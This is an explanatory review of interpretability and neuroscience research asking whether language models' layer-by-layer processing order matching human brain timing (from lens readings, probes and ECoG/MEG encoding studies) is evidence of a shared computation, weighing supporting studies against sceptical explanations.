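# When a human-like processing order in an AI model is evidence, and of what

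## What is compared when a model is said to process things in a human order

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained AI models, and neuroscientists who use AI models to study the brain often report that a model processes its input in the same order as people do. The most familiar example is language, where a model is said to process words first, then grammar, then meaning. Some of these researchers take the match as a sign that they have interpreted the model correctly, and others as a sign that the model and the human mind solve the problem in a similar way.

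When asked for the capital of Illinois, people are tempted to say Chicago, which is larger and better known than the true capital, Springfield. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, gave language models 42 questions of this kind and read off a provisional answer at every stage of the computation. In OLMo-2 13B, a mid-sized open model, the tempting city led in the middle stages and the true capital overtook it later. Psychologists describe something similar in people, where an intuitive answer comes up first and slower thought corrects it. The pattern depended on the model. In GPT-2, the smallest model tested, the tempting city led throughout, while in Llama-3.1 405B, the largest, the true capital did. On questions without a tempting alternative (Paris against Marseilles), the correct city led throughout in all three models.

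The strength of a human-like processing order as evidence depends on what a "stage" is in the model, how researchers read a provisional answer from it, and what the stage matches in humans.

### Reading a layer

Nearly all the language models in this literature are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token position. Interpretability researchers call this list the residual stream. A layer is one step of computation that reads the lists and adds something to them:

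$$x^{(\ell+1)} = x^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}(x^{(\ell)}) + \mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell)}(x^{(\ell)})$$

Here $x^{(\ell)}$ is the residual stream entering layer $\ell$. The attention term brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and the MLP term (a small network) works on each position separately. Before the first layer, the stream holds little more than the identity of the current token. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by a fixed "unembedding" matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers and the largest 48, so researchers often give a layer's depth as a fraction of the total.

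Processing order means the sequence in which a system makes different kinds of information available while handling one input. In a network, this is usually the order of the layers. The numbers in the residual stream are unlabeled, so researchers need tools to find out what information a layer holds.

A probe is a small classifier trained on the activity of a single layer to test whether some property, such as a word's part of speech, can be recovered from it. Researchers can train one at every layer and plot accuracy against depth, and claims about processing order are often claims about where these curves rise. A flexible enough classifier can find patterns in almost anything, so good studies include a control. In *The Ignition Index*, Rahbar (2026) measured how steeply probe accuracy climbs across the layers of twelve models, then repeated the measurement on eleven of them with randomly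 shuffled labels. Average steepness fell from 113.1 to 11.8, which indicates that most of the climb reflected real linguistic information. This control cannot show that the model uses the information, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, urge care about what follows from finding that information is present in a network.

A lens reads a next-word prediction from a middle layer. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the model's own output step early, as if the remaining layers did not exist. With $h_i$ for the residual stream after layer $i$, $\mathrm{LN}$ for a rescaling step and $W_U$ for the unembedding matrix, the reading is

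$$p_i = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_i))$$

where softmax turns scores into probabilities. Hu and colleagues used this lens for the capital cities. At each layer they compared the log probability of the right city with that of the wrong one, and they defined the "time to decision" as the layer from which the right city stays ahead for good.

The logit lens works only if middle layers store a concept in the same direction as the final layer does. Often they don't. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) summarises evidence that the readings are unreliable in early layers and that the method breaks down altogether on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. The tuned lens adds a trained correction for each layer,

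$$p_i = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_i + A_i h_i + b_i))$$

with the matrix $A_i$ and the vector $b_i$ chosen so that the reading comes as close as possible to the model's final output. This has a cost. On problems with an unspoken intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to show the final answer where the intermediate one should be. That is an awkward failure for anyone studying order, since it moves the end of the process towards the front.

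Gurnee and colleagues (2026), interpretability researchers at Anthropic, propose a third option, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It measures how a small change at a given layer alters the model's present and later outputs, averaged over a thousand prompts. They use it to divide the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 into "sensory", "workspace" and "motor" regions, terms from neuroscience. They warn that the boundaries could be artefacts of the lens. It finds almost nothing in the first third of the network, which could mean either that nothing of the kind is there or that the lens cannot detect it. Probes and other lenses raise the same doubt, because each tool measures the order in which information becomes readable by that tool, which may not be the order in which the model produces or uses it.

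### Timing a person

The easiest human measures to collect come from reading. An eye tracker records first-pass gaze duration, the time from when the eyes first land on a word until they move to another, typically around 200 milliseconds. Self-paced reading measures the time between button presses as people reveal a text one word at a time. Both measures suffer from spillover, where a word's difficulty shows up partly in the time spent on the following words because readers move on before they have finished processing it. The Maze task reduces this problem by having participants choose, at each step, which of two words can continue the sentence. They can hardly make that choice before they have understood the sentence so far. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) therefore expect Maze times to reflect the whole processing of a word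 and gaze durations only an early part.

Brain recordings give more direct access to timing. Electrodes on the scalp (EEG) pick up the N400, a negative voltage that many researchers link to processing meaning. It peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears, when a reader's eyes have usually left the word. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) records the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head, millisecond by millisecond, but locates their source only roughly. Electrocorticography (ECoG) is as fast and locates activity much more precisely because its electrodes lie on the surface of the brain. Its subjects are patients who need the electrodes for medical reasons, usually epilepsy, so samples are small and doctors decide which regions the electrodes cover.

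Functional MRI tracks blood oxygen, which takes seconds to respond to brain activity. A single scan often takes two seconds, long enough for someone reading a word every 250 milliseconds to get through eight words. Functional MRI can therefore show which brain regions correspond to a model's layer, but not the order of the steps in processing a single word. When researchers use such data to report that deeper layers correspond to "higher" brain regions, the order they report ranks regions. Reading it as an order in time also assumes that activity passes through those regions in turn.

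### Joining the two

Two statistical methods connect a model's layers with human data. One uses surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives a word in context. In base two, a word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with probability 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. People slow down at words with high surprisal. With a lens, a researcher can compute surprisal at every layer and test which layer's values best predict the human measure, after controlling for simpler factors such as word length and frequency.

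Kuribayashi and colleagues used the logit lens and the tuned lens to find which layers best fit each of 15 sets of human data. For every reading-time measure, the best-fitting layers under the two lenses were in the same fifth of the network or in neighbouring fifths. For the N400 recordings from the UCL corpus, the best fit was in the first fifth with the logit lens and in the last fifth with the tuned lens. This was the exception among their datasets, but a study using only that corpus and one lens could have placed the N400 at either end of the model, depending on the lens.

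The other method of comparison is the encoding model, a regression that predicts recorded brain activity from a layer's full activity instead of from one number per word. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is a typical case. Eight people read a chapter of *Harry Potter* in an MEG scanner, one word every half second. The researchers gave the 48-layer GPT-2 XL each word together with the 19 before it and recorded a layer's activity. They then fitted a ridge regression (a linear regression with a penalty on large weights) to predict the MEG signal from that activity in 25-millisecond windows. They cut the recording into ten continuous stretches and always tested on a stretch that the regression had not seen. Brain signals a moment apart resemble each other, so a random split would have leaked information about the test data into the training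 data. The brain score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

Averaged over time, layer 7 scored best. Good predictions appeared first at sensors over the visual areas at the back of the head, at 75 to 100 milliseconds, then over the temporal lobes at 175 to 250, and then further forward, over the anterior temporal and frontal lobes, at 250 to 375. Zhou and colleagues attribute the first peak to the mere sight of the word, even though the whole sequence looks like language moving through the brain. Their explanation is that a layer's activity reflects how frequent a word is, frequent words tend to be short, and the visual cortex responds to how much of the screen the letters cover. A good brain score at a given moment may therefore rest on something as simple as a word's length.

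Results from surprisal regressions and encoding models aren't directly comparable. A surprisal regression tests whether one meaningful quantity, how unexpected each word is to the model, tracks human effort. An encoding model for GPT-2 XL can be fitted using any weighted combination of 1,600 numbers per word.

### Depth and time

Claims about the order of processing across a model's layers are easy to confuse with claims about other sequences, such as the order in which the model acquires skills over thousands of training steps. That order can be compared with the way children learn. Rahbar examined copies of Pythia-410M saved during training and found that the steep climbs in its probe accuracy began around step 256 of 143,000. This finding concerns when the model's organisation developed. A skill that appears late in training may well sit in an early layer.

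The sequence of steps in written reasoning is another kind of order. When a model writes out its steps before answering, each token takes a pass through all the layers, so a page of reasoning takes hundreds of passes. Written steps and processing across layers can partly replace each other. Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the representations that they regard as the model's workspace and found that performance on arithmetic word problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once. What follows concerns the order across layers as a model processes a single input.

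Researchers treat depth as a stand-in for time because each layer needs the output of the one before. Rahbar calls the substitution "principled but imperfect". One major imperfection is that a person can spend longer on a hard word, whereas an ordinary transformer sends every token through the same number of layers. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) distinguishes depth, which is a fixed property of the architecture, from time, which a suitably built network can allot input by input. A model with a "time to decision" at layer 10 of 40 still runs the other 30 layers.

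A layer also has no fixed duration. In experiments with transformers of different depths trained on the same artificial data, *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) found that the networks spread the same computation over however many layers they had. This affects how to interpret conversions between layers and milliseconds. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) reports that people took about 31 milliseconds longer for each additional layer that a 24-layer vision model needed to settle on its answer. Over all 24 layers this comes to roughly three quarters of a second, yet even the fastest group of human responses averaged 3.2 seconds. The 31-millisecond figure describes how the extra time people need for harder images scales with the extra layers the model needs, not how long a mental step takes.

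Signals also travel differently in brains and transformers. Activity in the brain runs in loops, with later regions sending signals back to earlier ones, while a transformer runs only forwards within one pass. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), a commentary on the work of Gurnee and colleagues written at Anthropic's request, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache grant that layer depth "could mimic" the time course of human processing, but count the near-absence of self-sustaining activity as a key difference. They add that a model which produces text has a second time axis, the succession of tokens. The two axes interact in a way that has no obvious human parallel. A transformer processes all the words of a prompt in parallel, layer by layer, so at layer 3 the fifth word can draw on the fourth only as processed up to layer 2. A human reader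 who reaches the fifth word has generally processed the fourth further than that.

Some models have a third axis. Huginn-3.5B runs the same block of layers repeatedly, and Rahbar found that probe accuracy rose about twice as steeply across the repetitions as across the depth of the network. The researcher chooses which of the two corresponds to human time. Hu and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by comparing summaries of the whole process instead of matching moments to layers. Their summaries of the model's processing include how long the wrong answer led, and their summaries of human effort include response time and the number of times a person pressed backspace.

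### Three conclusions from one match

When a match between a model's layers and human data is real, people draw at least three different conclusions from it. Evidence for one may not affect the others.

Researchers may conclude that their interpretation of the model is correct, for instance that a certain layer processes grammar. This claim is about the model alone, so human data provide only indirect evidence about it. Researchers can test it more directly, without any comparison with people, by changing the model's internal activity and checking whether its behaviour changes as the interpretation predicts. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the internal representation of "Spanish" with that of "French" while the model was processing a Spanish passage. The model answered "French" when asked for the language and "Bonjour" when asked for the local word for hello, but it still continued the text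 itself in Spanish.

A second conclusion is that the model and the brain share a computation, meaning that both get from input to output by the same kind of steps. The usual evidence for this is brain scores. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) states that a high score establishes that the model's activity is informative about brain activity, but not why it is.

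People may also conclude from a human-like processing order that the model will behave as humans do, including in situations nobody has tested. The capital cities example suggests that processing order only weakly predicts behavior. GPT-2 made the error a hasty person would make without ever showing the two-stage sequence, while OLMo-2 13B showed the sequence and answered correctly.

How far a match should move anyone's opinion depends on a ratio. By Bayes' rule,

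$$\frac{P(\text{shared}\mid\text{match})}{P(\text{not shared}\mid\text{match})} = \frac{P(\text{shared})}{P(\text{not shared})} \times \frac{P(\text{match}\mid\text{shared})}{P(\text{match}\mid\text{not shared})}$$

where "shared" stands for the hypothesis that model and brain share a computation. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. The following numbers are purely illustrative. Take someone who starts at even odds and thinks that a shared computation would produce a match with probability 0.9. If a match would turn up with probability 0.6 even without a shared computation, say because any system must identify words before it can relate them, the ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and belief rises from 50% to 60%. If a match without a shared computation were a one-in-six accident, the ratio would be 5.4 and belief would rise to 84%. The match is the same in both cases, and so is the 0.9. For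 a sceptic who starts at 10%, the same two ratios lead to about 14% and 38%.

Further matches add less evidence than one might hope. Two matches with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each would raise even odds to a probability of 69%, but only if they are independent. Ten studies that share one confound provide little more evidence than one study.

The main task is therefore to find out how often a match would occur anyway. Riccio and Maturo (2026) do this in two ways in *The Depth of a Prediction*. They related the depth at which a model's prediction of a word forms to the time people spend reading that word, then repeated the analysis with the layers in random order and again with untrained networks. If the link had survived either change, it could not have come from what the model had learned to do in sequence. In the pooled data it survived neither. However, if the regression leaves out a property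 of the text that both delays the model's prediction and slows the reader, that property would also produce a link that disappears under both changes.

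## The view that a shared order shows a shared computation

Some researchers think a match in processing order would be improbable unless the model and the brain had arrived at similar computations, mainly because the two systems have so little else in common. People learn language from conversation, with a biological brain, whereas a language model learns by predicting the next word in an enormous body of text, and nobody designed it to resemble a brain. If both produced the same kinds of representation in the same sequence, they would probably have converged on similar ways of solving the problem. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues, 2025) compares this convergence to the wings of birds and bats, which evolved independently.

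### Layers and brain regions

The idea comes from research on vision. Daniel Yamins and colleagues in 2014, and Umut Güçlü and Marcel van Gerven in 2015, compared networks trained to recognise objects with the ventral visual pathway, a chain of brain areas that people and monkeys use to identify what they see. The networks' early layers best predicted activity in the early areas of the pathway, and their deeper layers best predicted activity in the later areas. This resemblance emerged even though the networks were trained only to name objects correctly, not to match the brain.

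Similar work on language gave less consistent results. Raugel and colleagues cite several studies in which a model's first layers fit sensory areas best and its deeper layers fit areas further up the hierarchy. In other studies, including one by Charlotte Caucheteux and Jean-Rémi King from 2022, the middle layers fit best, and in fMRI this often holds for many language areas at once. Caucheteux and King described the convergence between brains and algorithms as partial. Because fMRI is so slow, even a perfect match between layers and regions would not have shown whether the order in time also matched.

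### GPT-2 XL and a half-hour podcast

Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, studied timing directly with ECoG. Nine epilepsy patients, seven of whom had electrodes in the relevant areas, listened to a 30-minute podcast of about 5,000 words. The researchers gave GPT-2 XL the transcript and recorded the activity of all 48 layers. For each word, they used the model's activity at the previous word, with up to 1,023 words of context, so the model had not yet processed the word, just as the listener had not yet heard it. Any information about the word in these layers is therefore a prediction.

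The researchers compressed each layer's activity to 50 numbers per word. They fitted a separate encoding model for every combination of electrode, layer and lag, using 161 lags from two seconds before the word began to two seconds after. That made 7,728 models per electrode. The models predicted high-gamma power (70 to 200 hertz), which tracks the firing of nearby neurons. The researchers picked the electrodes with GloVe, an older method that gives a word the same numbers in every context, because picking them with GPT-2 XL would have made the argument circular.

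If $R_\ell(t)$ is the brain score of layer $\ell$ at lag $t$, the layer's peak time is

$$t^*(\ell) = \arg\max_t R_\ell(t)$$

and the correlation between $\ell$ and $t^*(\ell)$ measures temporal alignment, the tendency of deeper layers to match later brain activity best. The main analysis used the 1,709 words that GPT-2 XL had ranked as the most likely continuation. In the inferior frontal gyrus, which contains Broca's area, the correlation was 0.85. It was 0.92 in the anterior superior temporal gyrus and 0.93 at the temporal pole, the front tip of the temporal lobe. In the middle superior temporal gyrus, close to the early auditory cortex, the researchers found no clear order.

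The researchers repeated the analysis on 1,808 words that were not among the model's top five guesses. *The Temporal Structure of Language Processing in the Human Brain* (Goldstein, Ham and colleagues, 2023), a preprint of the same study, also gives the correlations for all words together.

| Area | Electrodes | Words the model predicted | Words it did not predict | All words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
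| Middle superior temporal gyrus | 28 | −0.24 | −0.10 | 0.56 |
| Anterior superior temporal gyrus | 13 | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Inferior frontal gyrus | 46 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Temporal pole | 6 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.75 |

The result for the middle superior temporal gyrus helps the argument. GPT-2 XL's middle layers predicted this area especially well, so if the method itself created the order, we would expect to see it there too. The 0.56 for this area when the analysis includes all words weakens the point, since it indicates some order. The inferior frontal gyrus is the most consistent of the four areas, and it also has the most electrodes.

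Overall, the middle layers still fit brain activity best, and layer 22 had the best fit in the inferior frontal gyrus. This raised the possibility that the other layers predicted brain activity only because they resemble layer 22. Goldstein and colleagues removed from each of the other layers whatever it shared with layer 22, and the order remained. They also found the same order with Llama 2, a newer model with 32 layers.

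The peaks spread out more in areas further along the language pathway. At the temporal pole, layer 1 peaked about 100 milliseconds before the word began and layer 48 about 400 milliseconds after it began. This fits older evidence that areas higher in the hierarchy gather information over longer stretches of speech. Goldstein and colleagues allow that the peak before the word could reflect either prediction or leftover activity from earlier words, and *Reassessing prediction in the brain* (2024) disputes that it reflects prediction.

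The correlations look more precise than they are. Each layer adds to the residual stream without replacing it, so neighbouring layers hold similar information and tend to peak at similar times. The 48 layers amount to far fewer than 48 independent observations, and the p-value for the inferior frontal gyrus (below one in a trillion) overstates the certainty. The researchers also compared the result with 100,000 random shufflings of the layers, but shuffling removes the similarity between neighbouring layers along with their order, so this test doesn't fix the problem. That similarity can't explain why the peaks drift in the predicted direction, though, as they did in three of the four areas in the main analysis.

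A correlation of 0.85 does not require a sequence of 48 steps. If the first 24 layers all peaked at one moment and the last 24 at a later one, the correlation would be 0.87. The real pattern in the inferior frontal gyrus has more than two steps, since layers 5, 25 and 45 peak one after another. But some groups of layers share a peak time, which Goldstein and colleagues attribute either to an imperfect match between layers and brain or to the time resolution of their recordings.

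### The control with interpolated layers

A shared order like this could arise without a shared computation. Because of how the researchers set up the comparison, the first layer mostly reflects the previous word, while the last layer, which produces the prediction, reflects the current one. Brain activity also shifts from reflecting the previous word to reflecting the current one around the time the current word starts. If the layers in between only mixed the two words in changing proportions, their peak times might still move from early to late. The model and the brain would then share little more than the order of the words in the story.

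Goldstein and colleagues tested this by constructing artificial layers that are mixtures of this kind and nothing else:

$$\tilde{h}_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,h_1 + \alpha\,h_{48}, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1$$

Here $h_1$ and $h_{48}$ are the activity of the first and last layers. They generated about a thousand mixtures, drew 46 at random, sorted them by $\alpha$ and placed them between the real first and last layers. They ran the timing analysis on this artificial network and repeated the procedure 10,000 times. The real network's correlation was significantly higher than those of the artificial networks (p < 0.01).

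The control therefore rules out the possibility that GPT-2 XL's layers matter only as evenly spaced points on a straight line from one word to the next. It is less clear how much of the order such a line would reproduce, because the researchers plot the correlations from the artificial layers without giving their values, and a p-value doesn't show how large they are. The p-value could be the same whether the artificial layers typically reached 0.2, in which case most of the order would depend on what the model computes along the way, or 0.8, in which case very little would.

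The control's 46 random draws are always spread fairly evenly, so the control does little to rule out a network that moves along the same straight line at an uneven pace, with most of the change in a few layers. The control also doesn't test other simple signals, such as a word's position in its sentence, which *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) found to account for most of GPT-2 XL's fit to a different set of ECoG recordings.

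The words that GPT-2 XL failed to predict offer some further evidence against the simple account. The last layer's top predictions are wrong for these words, so it can represent the current word only weakly. Still, the order in the inferior frontal gyrus hardly changed (0.81 against 0.85). The order in the anterior superior temporal gyrus did disappear, as we would expect if it depended on the last layer representing the right word.

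Unpredicted words also changed the timing. In the inferior frontal gyrus, the early layers peaked around 300 milliseconds after the start of an unpredicted word, but close to the start of a predicted one. Goldstein and colleagues suggest in the preprint that the brain does extra work to correct a failed prediction. GPT-2 XL has no counterpart to this delay because it uses the same number of layers for every word.

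### The comparison with symbolic features

Traditional linguistics also suggests an order of processing, from sounds to word parts to grammar to meaning. Goldstein and colleagues represented each of these levels as numbers and repeated the same analysis with the levels in place of the model's layers. For sounds, they coded 33 features of every phoneme, such as voicing and place of articulation. For word parts, they listed each word's morphemes (the smallest units that carry meaning). For grammar, they used the part of speech of the word and its neighbours in the sentence's parse tree. For meaning, they used numbers from spaCy, a standard language-processing program.

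These features predicted brain activity less well than GPT-2 XL did, and their peak times showed no significant order (p > 0.1). The researchers conclude that language models capture the brain's timing better than the classical symbolic approach, at least as implemented here, but acknowledge that many other implementations are possible. They have released the recordings so that defenders of other theories can test those theories on them.

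The lack of a significant order among the symbolic features is little evidence that the brain lacks a sequence from sound to meaning. Four levels give only four points to correlate, and with so few, even a correlation of 0.85, the same as GPT-2 XL's in the inferior frontal gyrus, has a p-value of 0.15 under the standard test. The symbolic features also covered less context, since most of them describe a single word or its own sentence, whereas GPT-2 XL could draw on up to 1,023 earlier words. And the features for meaning are not really symbolic, because they come from the internal activity of a small model trained to recognise names. The comparison does show that a model's layers predict the recordings better than these particular features.

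### Ten hours of audiobooks and 22 models

One model and one podcast could be a special case, so Raugel and colleagues looked for the same order in 22 models. They used existing MEG recordings of three people who had each listened to ten hours of audiobooks, and took nine layers from each model, spaced evenly between 10% and 90% of its depth. Their regression predicted a layer's activity from the brain signal at a given moment, the reverse of an encoding model, so a high score means that the signal at that moment carries much of the information in that layer. They defined a layer's peak time as the middle of the period in which its score stayed within 5% of its maximum, which is less sensitive to noise than the time of the single highest score.

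In the main comparison of nine models, the correlation between depth and peak time was 0.99, calculated after averaging the models' peak times. Averaging removes noise, but it can also hide irregularities, since nine models that each made one abrupt jump at a different depth would average out to a smooth slope. The correlations for individual models are more informative. All nine were significant, and the lowest was 0.85, for GPT-2 XL, the oldest of the nine. The match with the figure from the inferior frontal gyrus is a coincidence, but the finding itself has now appeared with different listeners, different stories and a different recording method.

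The nine models included Mamba and RecurrentGemma, which are not standard transformers. Mamba carries a running summary of the text forward from word to word, whereas a transformer draws directly on every earlier word. Raugel and colleagues consider Mamba's method closer to what a brain could do. Because the order appears in both kinds of model, they infer that the convergence doesn't depend on the architecture, though they say this still needs confirming with other designs.

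They also tested whether the order depends on how predictable a word is. If models and brains matched only because both predict upcoming words, the order should weaken for words that neither could predict. The correlation was 0.92 for the most predictable quarter of words and 0.83 for the most surprising quarter, and peak times did not differ significantly between the two groups.

### Training, size and context

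Raugel and colleagues' case depends heavily on when the order fails to appear. As an untrained baseline, they ran the same analysis on versions of the nine models with the same layers but random weights, and found no temporal alignment. Among trained models, the alignment increased with size. In the Pythia family, eight models trained in the same way on the same data, the correlation rose from 0.44 in the smallest (14 million parameters) to 0.96 in the largest (12 billion). With only nine layers, a correlation has to reach about 0.67 to be significant, so the smallest model shows no reliable order.

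Context had a similar effect. The correlation was 0.19 when Llama-3.2 3B processed each word without the preceding text, and 0.93 when it had 1,000 words of context. Most of the increase came within the first 50 words. This makes sense if the order reflects how the model gradually integrates a word into its context, because a model given only the word has no context to integrate it into.

These results strengthen the case because they count against several rival explanations. The regression method, the similarity between neighbouring layers and the rhythm of the story are the same for trained and untrained networks. If any of them were enough to produce the order, the untrained networks should show it too. In Bayesian terms, the untrained baseline lowers the probability of a match if there is no shared computation. The growth with model size adds to the case, since there is no obvious reason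 why a method that produced the order by itself would produce more of it in a larger model.

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a broader theory of convergence that Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, also predicts the growth with size. It holds that neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow and improve, because they are all modelling the same reality. In *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to the brain. If people represent that same reality, better models should also resemble people more. The paper reviews 25 fMRI studies and finds general support for this, including evidence that brain scores rise with the logarithm of model size. In one of those studies, however, Lin and colleagues found that larger models lose their advantage, or even do worse, once the analysis controls for the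 greater number of values that a larger model supplies to the regression. Raugel and colleagues avoid part of this problem by reducing every layer of every model to 50 numbers.

Some of the growth may reflect how hard the order is to measure. A layer's peak time is hard to locate when its score is nearly flat. The untrained networks matched brain activity very poorly, so their peak times may be mostly noise, which would hide an order even if one existed. Smaller models and shorter contexts also gave lower scores, though the difference was less extreme. Across all the models and context lengths in the study, how well a model matched the brain had a correlation of 0.54 with how closely its layers followed the brain's order. Raugel and colleagues interpret this as evidence that models match the brain better when their computations follow a similar path, but the order could also be easier to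 detect in models with higher scores.

The bidirectional models separate these two possibilities better. BERT and RoBERTa can use the words both before and after a given word, and wav2vec 2.0 does the same with recorded speech. All three matched brain activity about as well as the other models did, yet their layers showed no significant temporal alignment. This makes noise a less plausible explanation, and a good match with brain activity evidently doesn't guarantee a shared order. Raugel and colleagues point out that people also have to understand speech without hearing what comes next, so a model that reads only forwards is the closer comparison.

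This result complicates the view that all human-like orders are one phenomenon. Ian Tenney and colleagues reported in 2019 that BERT's layers follow the classical sequence from grammar to meaning. BERT therefore has a human-like processing order by that test, but not when its order is compared with the brain's timing. If temporal alignment indicates a shared computation, the sequence that probes find in BERT can't be sufficient evidence of one.

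### How far the authors take the conclusion

Goldstein and colleagues conclude that language models and the brain share internal computations. Goldstein told HealthDay that the biggest surprise was "how closely the brain's temporal unfolding of meaning matches" the sequence inside the models (*Study Finds Human Language Processing Mirrors How AI Understands Words*, 2026). Raugel and colleagues write that brains and language models share "a similar computational path" as well as similar representations.

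Neither group claims that the brain is a transformer. Goldstein and colleagues found the whole sequence of peaks within single brain areas, and two neighbouring parts of the inferior frontal gyrus had almost the same average peak time (155 and 152 milliseconds). They suggest that one area may do over time what the model does over layers, perhaps by feeding its output back into itself. On this reading, the brain and the model share the series of transformations that a word goes through, but may perform them with quite different machinery. Goldstein and colleagues also consider it possible that long-range connections between areas produce the sequence, and their recordings do not settle the question.

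Goldstein and colleagues also acknowledge that GPT-2 XL learned from an amount of text that would take a person hundreds or thousands of years to hear, and that it learned without sights, sounds or social contact. López-Cardona and colleagues partly ease the concern about the amount of text by reporting a study in which models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, matched fMRI recordings almost as well as models trained on billions. Goldstein and colleagues also acknowledge evidence that a layer's function can change with the input and the length of the context. This makes it difficult to say which linguistic operation a given layer shares with the brain, even if the order as a whole is real.

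Raugel and colleagues name three limits. MEG can't locate activity precisely, their main models learned from text whereas people learn from speech, and three listeners are too few to show how much people differ, although the order did appear in each of them. They also don't know whether a model's size and context length affect the order directly or only by making the model better at language. Next-word accuracy and temporal alignment rose together when they lengthened the context, but they found no significant link between the two when they compared models of different sizes.

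They also leave open what causes the convergence. It might come from training on next-word prediction, or from the structure of language, which every system that processes language has to deal with.

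## The view that a shared order is to be expected without a shared computation

If the structure of language produces the shared order, then any competent language system may show it, however that system works inside. Sceptics develop this idea into four arguments. They say that the task dictates much of the order, that people and models pick up the same useful features from the same language, that the tools used to examine a model can themselves create an order, and that inferring a shared mechanism from matching data is a logical mistake. The arguments differ in strength and apply to different kinds of evidence.

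### Parts before wholes

A system that works out what a phrase means from its words needs the words first. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) studied this constraint in an artificial language. Every sentence starts as one hidden symbol. Fixed rules replace it with a pair of symbols, then replace each of those with another pair, and after five rounds the sentence has 32 tokens. The researchers trained a five-layer transformer to predict the next token. Because they knew all the hidden symbols behind each sentence, they could test which ones each layer encoded.

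Before the first layer, the network's activity held only the current token. Layer 1 added the symbols underlying pairs of tokens, layer 2 those underlying groups of four, and layer 3 those underlying groups of eight. The match was less exact in the higher layers, with layer 3 already holding some information about groups of sixteen. The network was never trained on human language, so its order can't come from anything specific to people.

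A network could in principle recognise groups of eight tokens directly, without first recognising their parts, but it would have to memorise the strings. Each of the language's 32 symbols can unfold into $8^7$ strings, about 2.1 million, so there are some 67 million in total. A network that builds wholes from parts only has to learn the rules. Each symbol has eight, which makes 256 rules per level, or 768 for three levels. Parts come before wholes because there is far less to learn that way, and the same is true for a brain.

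This argument works well for sounds before words and words before phrases. It works less well for grammar before meaning, since a reader can know what "dog" and "bit" mean before working out who bit whom. It doesn't apply at all to the capital-city example, because neither Chicago nor Springfield is part of the other. The task doesn't require a model to favour the tempting city, Chicago, first, so that order is less expected and potentially more informative.

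Cagnetta and Acevedo also found that activity in deeper layers changes more slowly from one token to the next, both in the artificial language and when Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, read ordinary text. This is probably because a symbol that spans eight tokens stays relevant for longer than one that spans two. Slower change could also make deeper layers match later brain activity. Suppose the brain's response to every feature rises quickly and fades slowly. A feature that changes with each word will match brain activity best near the peak of the response, while a feature that lasts for many words blurs the response over time and shifts the best match towards the later, fading part. It is unclear how large this shift is in real recordings, but it can occur without a sequence of steps in the brain.

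### Features that suit many tasks

People and language models also deal with the same material. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* (Antonello and Huth, 2024) draws on this to question a popular argument for predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its input and learns from its errors. Models that are better at predicting the next word tend to have higher brain scores, and some researchers had concluded that the brain must be predicting words too.

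Antonello and Huth scanned five people with fMRI while each listened to about five hours of podcasts. They built encoding models from 97 representations of the same text, taken from language models, translation models and simpler tools such as part-of-speech taggers. The correlation between brain score and next-word prediction was 0.85, much as earlier studies found. *Open reviews* (2025), a page of published peer reviews, points out that Caucheteux and King found the same relationship in samples of around a hundred people.

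The researchers then measured how well each representation could predict the other 96, to gauge how generally useful its information is. This correlated with brain score at 0.86. They also measured how well each representation could predict the internal representations of a model that translates English into German. This correlated with brain score at 0.78, although none of the listeners spoke fluent German. The reasoning behind the predictive coding argument would also imply that people translate an English podcast into German as they listen. Antonello and Huth think it more likely that all three correlations have a common cause. Next-word prediction is one of many ways to discover features of language that are useful for almost anything, including predicting brain activity.

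Antonello and Huth found further evidence in the layers of GPT-2. Next-word prediction improved almost all the way to the last layer, while brain scores peaked 60% to 80% of the way through and then fell sharply. In the smallest GPT-2, the last of the twelve layers explained nothing about the brain beyond what the ninth explained. If some part of the brain represented next-word predictions as the model does, the last layer should have added something there. Antonello and Huth claim that encoding models don't currently support the theory of predictive coding. They don't regard their results as evidence against it, and they allow that fMRI may be too coarse to detect predictive coding.

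Other findings suggest that the shared material matters. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) reports that models trained with the same objective on data other than language had significantly lower brain scores, so the objective alone doesn't produce the match. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* used fMRI recordings of 112 people who heard *The Little Prince* in Mandarin, English or French. Brain scores changed little from layer to layer, and layers that take context into account did not consistently beat representations that give a word the same numbers in every context. The study attributes the match mainly to information about words that stays stable across layers. However, it mainly used BERT models, and in the MEG study by Raugel and colleagues, BERT followed the brain's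 timing much less closely than models that read only forwards.

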